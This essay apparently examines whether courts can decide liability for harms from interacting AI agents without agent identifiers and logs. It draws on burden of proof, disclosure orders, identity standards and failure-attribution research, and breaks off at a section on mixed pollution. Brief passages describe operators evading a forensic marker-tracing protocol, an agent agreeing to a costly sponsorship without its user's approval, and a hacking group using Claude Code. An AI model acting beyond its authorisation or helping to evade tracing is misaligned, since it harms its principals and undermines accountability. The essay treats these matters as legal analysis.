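# Can courts wait for AI agent identifiers and logs, or must they rule without them?

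## The dispute, and what a court can and cannot postpone

Liability law settles who pays when one party harms another. An injured party normally has to prove who did the harm and how, and AI agents can make both hard to prove. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or messages. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. When agents with different principals interact and harm results, it may be unclear whose agent acted or how much each one contributed. Some lawyers want technical means of tracing agents in place before anyone assigns liability. Others think courts can manage with the methods they already use for harms that many parties could have caused.

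Suppose three haulage companies, A, B and C, each use an AI agent to arrange collections from a cold store. The agents exchange messages on a shared channel and update a common stock record. One night the record wrongly shows a hall as empty, the control system cuts the cooling, and company D, which owns the fish in that hall, loses $900,000. Assume that D did nothing wrong and that any company whose agent caused the loss is liable for it, so only the facts are in doubt.

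They could be in doubt in two ways. The first is missing identity. Suppose a single false message emptied the record, and it came from a login that all three agents share, so nobody can show which agent did the harm. The second is missing share. Suppose instead that all three agents sent wrong counts, each partly relying on the others' counts, so everybody knows who contributed but nobody can say how much of the loss belongs to each. The difference matters for fairness. Every defendant did something wrong if only the shares are missing, but if the identity is missing, two of the three companies are innocent, and any rule that makes all three pay is unfair to those two.

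Three things would help D, and people often confuse them. An agent identifier is a durable, checkable label that ties an agent, or one running copy of it, to a responsible person or company. D could use it to find out who sent the false message. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what an agent received, sent and did, including its exchanges with other agents. Causal attribution means showing which agent's conduct caused a harm, and in what share. Somebody must infer this from records, and even complete records may not support a conclusion. For example, a log could prove that B's agent read A's wrong count a second before sending its own, without showing whether B's agent would have sent the same number anyway.

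### Two positions, and a proposal to start now

One side holds that identifiers, logs and causal attribution must exist before liability can be fair. Without them, a court has to choose between leaving D with its loss and holding companies liable for things their agents may not have done. Companies in A's position also cannot insure against or prevent harms if they cannot know which ones they will be liable for. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, therefore wants policymakers to mandate traceability before accidents "force courts to improvise".

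The other side answers that courts regularly improvise. They ruled on rivers polluted by many factories long before anyone could trace a molecule to a pipe. When a judge cannot measure how much each company contributed to the harm, the judge can use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as market share or land area that stands in for that contribution. A judge can also apply a presumption, which takes a fact as proved until the other party disproves it, or a legal fiction, which treats something as true even though it is known to be false or has not been shown. The judge can also choose how the loss falls when several companies are liable. Under joint and several liability, D may collect everything from A and leave A to seek contributions from B and C. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so D bears the share of any company that is missing or insolvent. On this view,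 demanding perfect traces would treat companies that run AI agents more leniently than courts ever treated polluters.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer courts a legal fiction made for AI and point to older ones. A Roman master was liable for a slave's business dealings up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. Corporate personhood lets a court hold a firm accountable although it has no body or mind. Mukherjee and Chang call their own fiction "permeable" because the court examines the AI system only to see through it to the people who built, deployed and used it. They do not want to make the AI a legal person, because that could shield the humans behind it.

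Under this method, the court first uses three features of the AI system to assess human fault. It treats the goals built into the system as a proxy for intent, the system's capacity to predict outcomes as one for foresight, and its safety design as one for whether somebody met the standard of care. The court then draws a graph with people, companies and AI agents as nodes, and arrows between them for commands, design choices and the launching of further agents. It weights each arrow as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it matters for blame.

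In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Suppose the developer's files show that it rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, that internal tests had flagged the copying, and that the system logged a warning of probable infringement before going ahead. The method would then assign the developer a large share of the blame. If the developer had built sound safeguards and the user had deliberately got round them, most of the blame would move to the user. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen the behaviour that caused the harm, and no weak safeguard made it possible, the method assigns no fault.

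The method is a sensible way to organise evidence about a known defendant, and it is hardly a fiction. Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, for whom a legal fiction is either a statement made in full or partial awareness that it is false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. Inferring what a company wanted from the reward function it wrote is much closer to ordinary circumstantial evidence. The method helps D little if the identity is missing, because D does not know which company to connect to the false message, and so there is no arrow to weigh. In the hiring, policing and rent-pricing cases that Mukherjee and Chang work through, the plaintiffs already knew which vendor's software they were complaining about. The method helps more if the share is missing, since a court could compare how carelessly A, B and C each designed and supervised their agents,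 but the court would still need a way to convert "heavy" and "moderate" into dollars.

The proposal to act now is also awkward because its best evidence is a log entry. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the available records limit their method, and they ask legislatures to require record-keeping for high-risk systems. They concede more when they discuss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 1.5 million of them, according to press reports in February 2026. An agent there may act on strategies absorbed from thousands of others, and the resulting harm "may be untraceable to any single human principal's choices". They would then look to the platform operator, whose decision to allow unmoderated exchanges is itself a choice about safety. D could try the same argument against whoever runs the shared channel and let three agents use one login.

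Existing law offers another way to avoid part of the problem. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from the US law on employers and human agents. A principal may be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent, separately from any liability for what the agent did. When an AI agent chooses other agents for parts of its task, Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat that choice as a matter of supervision. This would let D challenge decisions that A's managers made openly and that A probably documented in emails and contracts. D would still have to connect the poor supervision to the spoiled fish.

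### The duty to decide

Courts cannot literally wait for identifiers and logs. A court hearing D's claim has to rule on the evidence the parties can bring, even if that evidence falls short.

Part of this duty is to rule even when the law is unclear. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, whose original wording is reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024), a judge can be prosecuted for denial of justice if he refuses to judge because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. According to *Les institutions judiciaires*, a French textbook on the courts, a judge who persists in refusing after a warning from superiors still faces a fine of 7,500 euros and a ban from public office of five to twenty years. A French judge therefore cannot tell D to come back once parliament has legislated on AI agents.

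But Article 4 is about gaps in the law, and D's problem is a gap in the facts. Legal systems handle factual gaps with the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses on a point if the evidence does not settle it. In *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 House of Lords case about child protection, Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. A court must find either that a fact happened or that it did not, and cannot find that it might have. If the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

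The burden of proof usually lies on the party seeking relief from the court. Alliance for Children's Rights' *Schaffer ex. rel. Schaffer v. Weast* (2018) summarises a 2005 US Supreme Court decision that shows how strong this default is. Parents were challenging a school's education plan for their disabled child under a statute that did not assign the burden. The Court put it on the party seeking relief, in practice normally the parents. In the cold-store accident, D is the party seeking relief.

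*Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (Leggatt, 2023), a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses a shipping case that shows what it means to lose in this way. The *Popi M* sank in deep water, in near perfect weather, after the sea flooded her engine room. Her owners claimed on their insurance and blamed a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed years of wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge thought a submarine collision highly improbable but the insurers' theory even less likely, so he found for the owners. The House of Lords reversed his decision because he had overlooked the option of finding that the owners had not proved their case. The owners lost, and nobody ever established why the ship sank.

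"Not proven" is therefore a ruling for the defendant, and it is usually final, because in most systems a party who has lost cannot bring the same claim again when better records turn up. A court that dismisses D's claim for lack of logs leaves D with the 900,000 dollar loss rather than postponing the question until technology improves.

Leggatt also discusses a puzzle in which only the wrongdoer's identity is missing. A blue bus negligently runs somebody down, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. Leggatt thinks this is not enough for the claimant to win, but about two thirds of his audience thought it was when he polled them. He accepts that the figure makes it more probable than not that the bus was the defendant's, but he objects that too much relevant information is missing and that the figure does not concern this particular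 accident. Evidence of routes and timetables would help. He says that most scholars agree the claimant fails, though after fifty years they still disagree about why.

If A's agent had sent 80% of the messages on the shared channel that month, D would face the same objection. D's case is weaker still when the three companies are equally likely suspects. The probability that any one company's agent sent the message is a third, so D's claim fails against each of them, although one of their agents certainly sent it.

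Long chains of agents make proof harder because the probabilities of the links multiply. Leggatt describes a case in which somebody may have switched off a sick baby's oxygen. The judge used illustrative numbers: a 55% probability that anybody had turned the tap and, if so, a 60% probability that a student nurse had done it by accident. A court that took each question separately would find that the nurse did it, but 60% of 55% is 33%, which is well short of probable. Leggatt accepts this logic but dislikes using numbers, since there is rarely any real basis for them. A plaintiff who has to prove that an instruction passed from one agent to a second and then to a third faces the same problem, because each link may be more likely than not while the whole chain is unlikely.

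### The clock that runs against the victim

D could wait to sue until tracing has improved, but it would risk missing the limitation period, the statutory deadline for bringing a claim. In England the period for most claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) is six years. In Germany it is ordinarily three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim and the debtor's identity, or would have learned of them but for gross negligence. This gives a victim who cannot identify the debtor more time, but only up to a longer absolute limit that applies whatever the claimant knew.

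In other legal systems, the time limit for suing can run out before a victim knows whom to sue. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy did not know which company had made it. She sued after the Supreme Court of California had relaxed the requirement to identify the manufacturer, but the same court held that she was too late. The time limit had started when she suspected wrongdoing, and neither her ignorance of the manufacturer's identity nor the unfavorable state of the law had paused it. Victims of AI agents who are advised to wait for better infrastructure could lose their claims in the same way.

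### What a court can do in the meantime

Courts must eventually decide a case, but they can stay (suspend) it, for instance until a criminal investigation or a related appeal has finished. But the US Supreme Court held in *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936) that a stay must not be immoderate in length, and a stay until the industry adopts agent identifiers would have no foreseeable end.

Orders for disclosure are likely to help D more. A, B and C must produce relevant records, and in many cases outsiders must too. English courts can order an innocent third party mixed up in a wrong to reveal who the wrongdoer is, and US courts can authorise subpoenas to internet companies for the same purpose before the defendant has been identified. The channel's operator may hold network addresses or billing data that distinguish one user of the shared login from another. Identifying the user this way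 would make the dispute an ordinary case.

Courts can also grant an interim injunction, which holds until trial, on weaker evidence than a final judgment needs. Leggatt mentions an English practitioners' handbook that puts the required "real prospect of success" at somewhere above 25%, though he cites the figure as part of a fashion for numbers that he distrusts. If that is roughly right, D might obtain an order suspending the shared login even with three equally likely suspects. The order could prevent another accident, but it would not compensate D for this one.

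A plaintiff can sometimes sue without knowing who the defendant is. In February 2010 Microsoft sued "John Does 1–27" in a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) that sent spam. Microsoft did not know who ran it, but it knew which internet domains the operators used to send their commands. The court ordered the registry to cut off 277 of those domains without first hearing the defendants. Nobody defended the case, and a default judgment eventually gave Microsoft the domains. In 2011 Microsoft sued a domain provider and 22 unnamed defendants over another botnet, Kelihos. It settled with the provider, kept investigating, and in January 2012 amended its complaint to accuse a programmer in St Petersburg, who denied running the botnet.

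These suits are good evidence that a court can act against unidentified defendants without any system of identifiers. They worked because Microsoft mainly wanted the harm to stop, and a known third party controlled the domains. D, however, wants 900,000 dollars, which nobody can collect from an unidentified defendant. The limitation period also still applies. California lets a plaintiff sue defendants under fictitious names and fill in the real names later, but most US federal appeals courts do not treat not knowing a defendant's name as the kind of mistake that lets a plaintiff add a defendant after the limitation period has ended.

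Records can be lost in the meantime, so courts order parties to keep them. The largest example involving AI is the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI in New York. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected, citing privacy and burden, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court released OpenAI from preserving new conversations from 26 September onwards, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

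The order required no new statute or technology, and it preserved potential evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have routinely deleted. It also shows the limits of such orders, since it could not recover what OpenAI had deleted before May 2025 and covered only data that ChatGPT already generated. It seriously intruded on the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and the later narrowing and the removal of identifying details can be read as concessions needed to keep the order tolerable. An interaction log for every AI agent would raise the same privacy objection permanently.

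### Lost records and records that nobody made

If a party destroys evidence, a court may infer that the evidence was bad for that party. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs this inference for electronic records in US federal courts. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court must first find that the party should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace the lost information. The wording that e-Discovery Team reproduces also covers information lost during the litigation. The Boston Bar Association's *The Impact of Recent Revisions to Fed. R. Civ. P. 37(e)* explains that even then, the court may draw an adverse inference only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of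 the evidence, not if it was merely careless.

This gives D some protection against a haulier that wipes its agent's history the morning after the accident, but almost none against one whose agent never kept a history. The rule creates no duty to preserve anything, as the Federal Judicial Center points out, and certainly no duty to create records. A record that never existed is also hard to describe as lost. This creates a poor incentive, because a company that logs its agents carefully builds up evidence against itself and a duty to preserve it, while a company that logs nothing has nothing to hand over or destroy.

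A logging statute could help a victim even when the log itself has been lost. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, identifies two ways in which ignoring a separate legal duty to keep records can count against a party that has lost data. If the party knew of the duty and usually complied with it, a court may infer that the loss was intentional. If the duty exists to protect people like the victim, a court may conclude that the party should have foreseen a lawsuit from them.

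People who say that courts lack the records to rule on AI agents tend to mix up three situations. In the first, A has a complete log and refuses to produce it. Waiting makes sense here, because the log exists and the court can order A to disclose it. In the second, A's agent kept no log, and no order or delay will produce one, although D can still look for traces in the records of B, C or the channel. In the third, D needs a record that only future systems will make, such as a verified identifier on every message. If a legislature made such identifiers compulsory a week after the accident, they would not show who sent the false message that night. New infrastructure can help only with accidents that happen once it is running, so D's judge gains nothing by waiting for it.

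Unlike a court, a legislature has no equivalent of Article 4 obliging it to answer by a certain date, and it may reasonably want to see which identifiers work before it makes one compulsory. Srinivasan addresses policymakers, and read that way, the case for traceability does not conflict with the duty of courts to decide. But waiting is also a policy, even if nobody voted for it with AI agents in mind, because the existing burden of proof stays in force and victims who cannot meet it bear the loss.

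A legislature can change who bears the burden of persuasion without waiting for any technology. Under a "true doubt" rule that the US Department of Labor used to apply to certain benefit claims, the injured worker won when the evidence was evenly balanced. O'Connor, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich*, describes the rule as shifting the burden of persuasion to whoever opposed the claim. The Supreme Court struck it down in its 1993 term because it conflicted with a federal statute on administrative procedure, which Congress could amend. A legislature could likewise presume that every company whose agent used a shared login caused the resulting loss unless it proves otherwise, and A, B and C would then have a strong reason to start keeping logs.

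## The proposal to require agent identifiers and logs first

Srinivasan would have policymakers require logging rather than leave a presumption to encourage it, because agents increasingly pass work to other agents. A user gives a request to one agent, which splits it into parts and sends each to a specialist agent that a different company may have built. The lead agent, not a human, picks that combination of agents while the task is running.

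She argues that existing law assumes a shorter chain, in which a developer builds an AI system, a deployer installs it and a user directs it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, follows this pattern. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But when systems from three companies interact, the statute does not help a court choose among the companies.

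Srinivasan describes three areas of law that are hard to apply to AI agents. One is product liability, where the component-parts doctrine generally protects the maker of a sound part when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The doctrine works well for a valve that an engineer selects for a boiler. But if company X's lead agent calls an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z, a court would have to decide whether X assembled a product whose parts it never specified.

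Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did not authorise them. A haulage firm, for example, is liable for its driver's crash. Srinivasan therefore overstates the rule when she says that a court must find a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. She also says that a deployer may not even know which agents its own agent called, and she is right that the rule fits the relationship between a deployer and those agents poorly. Another company's agent looks more like an independent contractor than an employee, and whoever hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness.

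The law on joint tortfeasors covers people whose wrongs combine to cause a single harm. A plaintiff has to connect each of them to the harm, and the court needs some basis for dividing the damages. Srinivasan thinks that without a record of what the agents passed to one another, the plaintiff has almost no chance of showing which agent caused the harm, and the court has no evidence for apportioning fault.

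Of these difficulties, only the one about joint tortfeasors comes from missing records. Even if X had logged every message, the law would still be unsettled on whether X assembled a product or whether Y's agent resembles a contractor. Courts can answer such questions now by deciding the first case that raises them.

Srinivasan proposes three mandates. Regulators would require a log entry at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A common identity standard would let people trace each agent in a chain to its developer. Finally, legislators would set rules for allocating liability when agents from several developers combine without human authorisation. She suggests joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the lead agent's developer is primarily responsible.

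Legislators could accept everything Srinivasan says about traceability and still adopt her liability rule first, without the logs or identifiers. A user who gave a task to X's agent knows that X's agent led the work, so a presumption against X could apply today. Joint and several liability requires the court to know who took part, but not each party's share. Proportional fault depends much more on records of the handoffs.

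Her identity mandate would need adjusting for the cold store. She would tie each agent to its developer, but A, B and C might all have bought the same agent from the same developer. D could not then tell from the identifier on the false message which haulier to sue. D needs an identifier that can be traced to the principal. There is also no lead agent among the three, so a presumption against the lead agent's developer would apply to nobody.

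The case for acting early is still strong, because a company can cheaply log a message when sending it but cannot log it a year later. Srinivasan mentions automated trading, where US regulators ordered an audit trail after the 2010 Flash Crash, decentralised finance, and networks of connected devices. She says cascading failures in all three showed the need to build in traceability beforehand, but she does not work through any example.

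*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls such infrastructure a precondition for any legal and economic system that contains autonomous machines. Its best argument is that if legislators make companies liable for their agents regardless of fault, companies that cannot track their agents cannot manage or insure the exposure and may stop using them. That seems too strong, since an insurer could spread the risk over all hauliers. But an insurer that could not tell careful hauliers from careless ones would have to charge them the same premium, so the premium would give none of them a reason to take care.

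### Whose agent it was, and which agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man in 2030 who lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-based service and send out a group of small open-source Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. The agent that approved one of the routes had identified itself as a particular build of Claude, but nobody admits to running it.

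Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. Thin identity ties every action of an AI to a human principal, much as know-your-customer rules in banking tie a payment to a person. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into distinct, lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved. They think the law will need thick identity because humans cannot fully control agents that make many decisions nobody reviews. They expect a competent agent to avoid conduct that would make it lose the resources it needs.

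D needs only thin identity to learn whether A, B or C must pay. Whether B was running one agent or eighteen doesn't matter to D. Thick identity serves deterrence, so a court can award compensation without a theory of how to tell one AI from another.

To provide both kinds, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to identifiable owners. This would work well for contracts, since the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that shows no certificate, but less well for accidents. In their design, an A-corp legally acts only when an AI presents its certificate, so a false stock message sent without one could not be attributed to any A-corp. D would then be no better off than without A-corps, unless the channel rejected unsigned messages.

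Once a court has identified who may be responsible, it must decide what that party did wrong. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would make the interaction log the main evidence for this. One of Yao's cases, from a *New York Times* report, involves a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have a court search the log for the point where the agent departed from the task and check whether it ever asked him to approve the sponsorship. These findings would help the court divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

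Yao's framework covers dealings between a human and an AI system, and Yao thinks tort law can already divide liability once courts can see those dealings. The paper therefore supports the logs-first position less than its emphasis on logs suggests. The framework also leaves out much of what D needs, because A's managers may have given sensible instructions and all of the damage may have come from what the three agents sent to one another.

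### What exists so far

Proposals to label agents predate the current standards work. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator would know whom to approach after an incident. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of co-authors extended the idea to shared systems that attribute actions, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Arbel and colleagues count the 2024 proposal among those that could solve the problem of thin identity but not thick identity.

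Parts of this now exist. Srinivasan lists several as of June 2026, and Hood's *AGTP Identifier Chain* (2026) is a detailed draft of how identifiers and logs could fit together.

| Project | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) and Agent2Agent (Google) | How agents communicate with tools and with each other | Public and in use; the Model Context Protocol has a revision dated 28 July 2026 |
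| OpenTelemetry conventions | A common format for tracing agents' actions, tool calls and decisions | Public; adoption is voluntary |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative (NIST, the US standards agency) | Agent identity and authentication | Under way since February 2026, with a concept paper on identity and authorisation |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Government guidance on agents | Public since January 2026 |
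| W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Open standards for agent identity and discovery | In development |
| Hood's draft | A chain of identifiers and signed records | Individual draft from May 2026; expires on 27 November 2026 |

None of these requires A, B or C to do anything. Srinivasan complains that the pieces are being developed without a law requiring their use. The EU's AI Act does require record-keeping for high-risk systems, but those duties do not yet apply.

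Blycha and colleagues add that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A court can often find that out by ordering disclosure of the billing records for the agent's account.

Under Hood's draft, each agent would have an Agent-ID, which is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a signed founding document that names the accountable owner. Receiving systems would have to refuse any request that carried an Agent-ID but no Owner-ID. Each request, response and action would have its own number, and each signed record would include the hash of the agent's previous record. Altering or deleting a record would break its link to the next one, and auditors would have to treat such a break as evidence of forgery or omission.

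If A, B, C and the channel had all used this system, D would know whose agent sent the false message. But Hood's draft is one author's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and under its rules people should cite the draft only as work in progress. A tamper-evident record also shows only that nobody changed the entry afterwards, so if B's agent reported that the hall was empty when it was full of fish, the log would preserve the wrong report.

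### Tracing an agent through its vendor

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents without requiring everyone to register first. It starts from the fact that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the agent's language model. The victim sees what the agent did but not who ran it. The vendor keeps logs linked to customer accounts but cannot tell which session did the damage. For example, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was attributed only when the company's investigation was connected with OpenAI's.

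An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent will read, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The investigator notes when the agent read it and sends vendors the marker and a narrow time window. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches, each linked to an account.

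A unique code works against an operator who is not hiding, but one who is can destroy the code by running all incoming text through a paraphrasing program. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood or the style of a web page. The investigator secretly draws several features from a long list and rewrites the content to display them. The vendor then looks for sessions that show enough of those features. An operator who tries to remove every listed feature will also remove information the agent needs.

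They tested the protocol on messaging agents with 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web-scraping agents with 10,000 pages to mark and about 200,000 unmarked ones, and on a hacking agent with fifteen purpose-built challenges. The search found every unique code that reached the model in the conversations and hacking challenges. The results for combinations of five features were less tidy:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
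|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches matter because a vendor may have many sessions running at once. With 10,000 conversations in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting with nine features lowered the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. Such a list is good enough to start an investigation, which is how Chocron and colleagues present it, but a court could not hold a company liable just because its account was on the list.

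The protocol also works only if a vendor hosts the model, keeps logs linked to accounts and answers requests honestly, and if an investigator can put content where the agent will read it. The protocol does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

A marker planted after the accident would help D little, because at best it would reveal which accounts run the three agents now. However, the logs that Chocron and colleagues assume also contain the model's output. If the hauliers bought access to their models under separate accounts, a vendor could search that night's records for the session that produced the false message. D could seek this search through an ordinary disclosure order if the vendor still had the logs.

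Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods of investigation are "sufficient for individual incidents". They are concerned about volume, because each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations. They compare this to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US agency that analyses the submissions processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, but its backlog still grew.

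This concession supports the view that courts need not wait, because a judge decides one incident at a time. The volume of incidents is a poor reason to turn away a plaintiff who has a $900,000 claim and can afford an investigation. It is a good reason for vendors and regulators to build faster tracing, and it matters a great deal to victims whose losses are too small to justify an investigation.

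### Whether a complete log names a cause

Suppose D gets every log it asks for. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure in such records. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three human experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. A step counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, which is close to the legal but-for test of causation. The experts spent about 84 hours on this work and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

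Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When the model read a whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time for the automatically built systems and 12% of the time for the hand-built one. When the model read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it detected, it identified the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

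Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from earlier steps, then trace errors along that map. On the same 184 failures, this method named the right agent in 72.3% and the exact step in 52.7%. Newer models also do better without special methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the study's logs from the hand-built system, but the right step in only 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of just 28 logs. The study also found that the internal activations of small open models contain more information about the faulty step than the models' answers do, so further improvement is probably possible.

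Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its builders made 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into runs that had succeeded (*ReCast*, 2026). On part of this benchmark, Deng and colleagues identified the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. But Xu and Gao found that inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors.

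Models that Xu and Gao had not trained on the benchmark did not seem to rely much on the giveaway the two tested, so their results do not show that Deng and colleagues' method relied on it. The benchmark is still a poor guide to cases like D's, because its builders knew the cause they had inserted for each failure, while D's loss may have had three causes.

Human experts also disagree about what logs show. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three screened experts, given the complete logs of 289 runs, differed over the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas about how the agents should have done the task. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that several attributions can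 be valid at once.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with at least two of three annotators choosing the same critical error in 98.2% of runs on one benchmark and 91.9% on another. The two results are compatible, since two experts can agree while the third disagrees. A civil court does not need experts to be unanimous, so their evidence should often be useful. In a real lawsuit, though, A, B and C would each look for an expert whose view of correct procedure suited them.

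Even a complete log, read perfectly, would not always identify a single cause. In the version of the accident in which all three agents sent wrong counts, the result of the but-for test depends on how the control system is set. If it cuts the cooling only when all three agents report zero, correcting any one count would have saved the fish, so the test implicates all three hauliers. If two reports of zero are enough, correcting a single count would have changed nothing, so the test clears all three. In either case, the test does not determine how to split the 900,000 dollars.

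Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, if a mistake were corrected, the later steps would also go right, and by blaming the earliest mistake when several are decisive. In the cold store, this would put the whole loss on the haulier whose agent reported first. Blaming the earliest mistake is sensible for a programmer deciding what to repair, but a court would need a reason, not found in the log, to make the first haulier pay for everything.

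An expert might learn more by experimenting. To test whether A's wrong count misled B's agent, the expert could restore B's agent to its state that night, remove A's message and run the agent a thousand times. If the agent still reported zero in 700 runs, A's message probably made no difference to B's count. Deng and colleagues cite several research groups that already use replays or repeated runs to find causes. However, a replay requires the same model version, settings, tools and stock data, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model before trial. The result would also be a frequency, from which the judge would still have to make a finding of fact.

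### What logging costs and whom it misses

A log that lets somebody replay an agent's decisions is also very intrusive. Hood's records hold a fingerprint of each request, which protects its contents, but a court cannot learn those contents unless somebody kept the text. Removing personal details is not always possible either. Chocron and colleagues ran their hacking agent only on challenges they had built, yet they withheld all its raw conversation logs because a few contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data.

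The tracing protocol is less intrusive than a universal register because operators do not have to reveal their identity continuously and the vendor runs the search internally. But the vendor must keep everyone's sessions linked to their accounts for some time, and each search covers the sessions of many people unconnected to the incident.

The costs also fall unevenly. Analysing a log after an accident is cheap by the standards of litigation. The experts who labelled Who&When needed less than half an hour per failure on average, though a disputed log in a lawsuit would take longer. Logging every handoff, however, is a continuing cost for every company, including those that never have an accident. A large haulier can spread the cost of secure storage and identity checks over thousands of loads, but a firm with two lorries cannot. A legislature could reduce this burden by requiring logs only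 from agents that control something dangerous or valuable, or by making software suppliers keep the logs for their customers.

Open models that people run on their own machines are harder to cover because no vendor has a record of what they do. A malicious operator can escape the tracing protocol by switching to one. Chocron and colleagues reply that even malicious operators often prefer hosted models because these are more capable, and they cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. That preference may change as open models improve. A logging mandate would still cover law-abiding companies that host their own models, but the operators whom victims most need to find are the least likely to comply.

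Some companies also do not know which agents they should log. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff who use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems, so that agents are checked on entry and the check does not rely on every operator. The operator of the cold store's channel could have done something similar without any new standard by giving A, B and C separate logins. D would then probably have known whose agent sent the false message.

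## Pollution from many sources

For decades, US courts mostly ruled for the polluters in cases about mixed pollution. Each company that polluted independently owed only for the damage it had caused. A victim who could not prove how much damage each company had caused usually got nothing.

### When nobody can divide the damage

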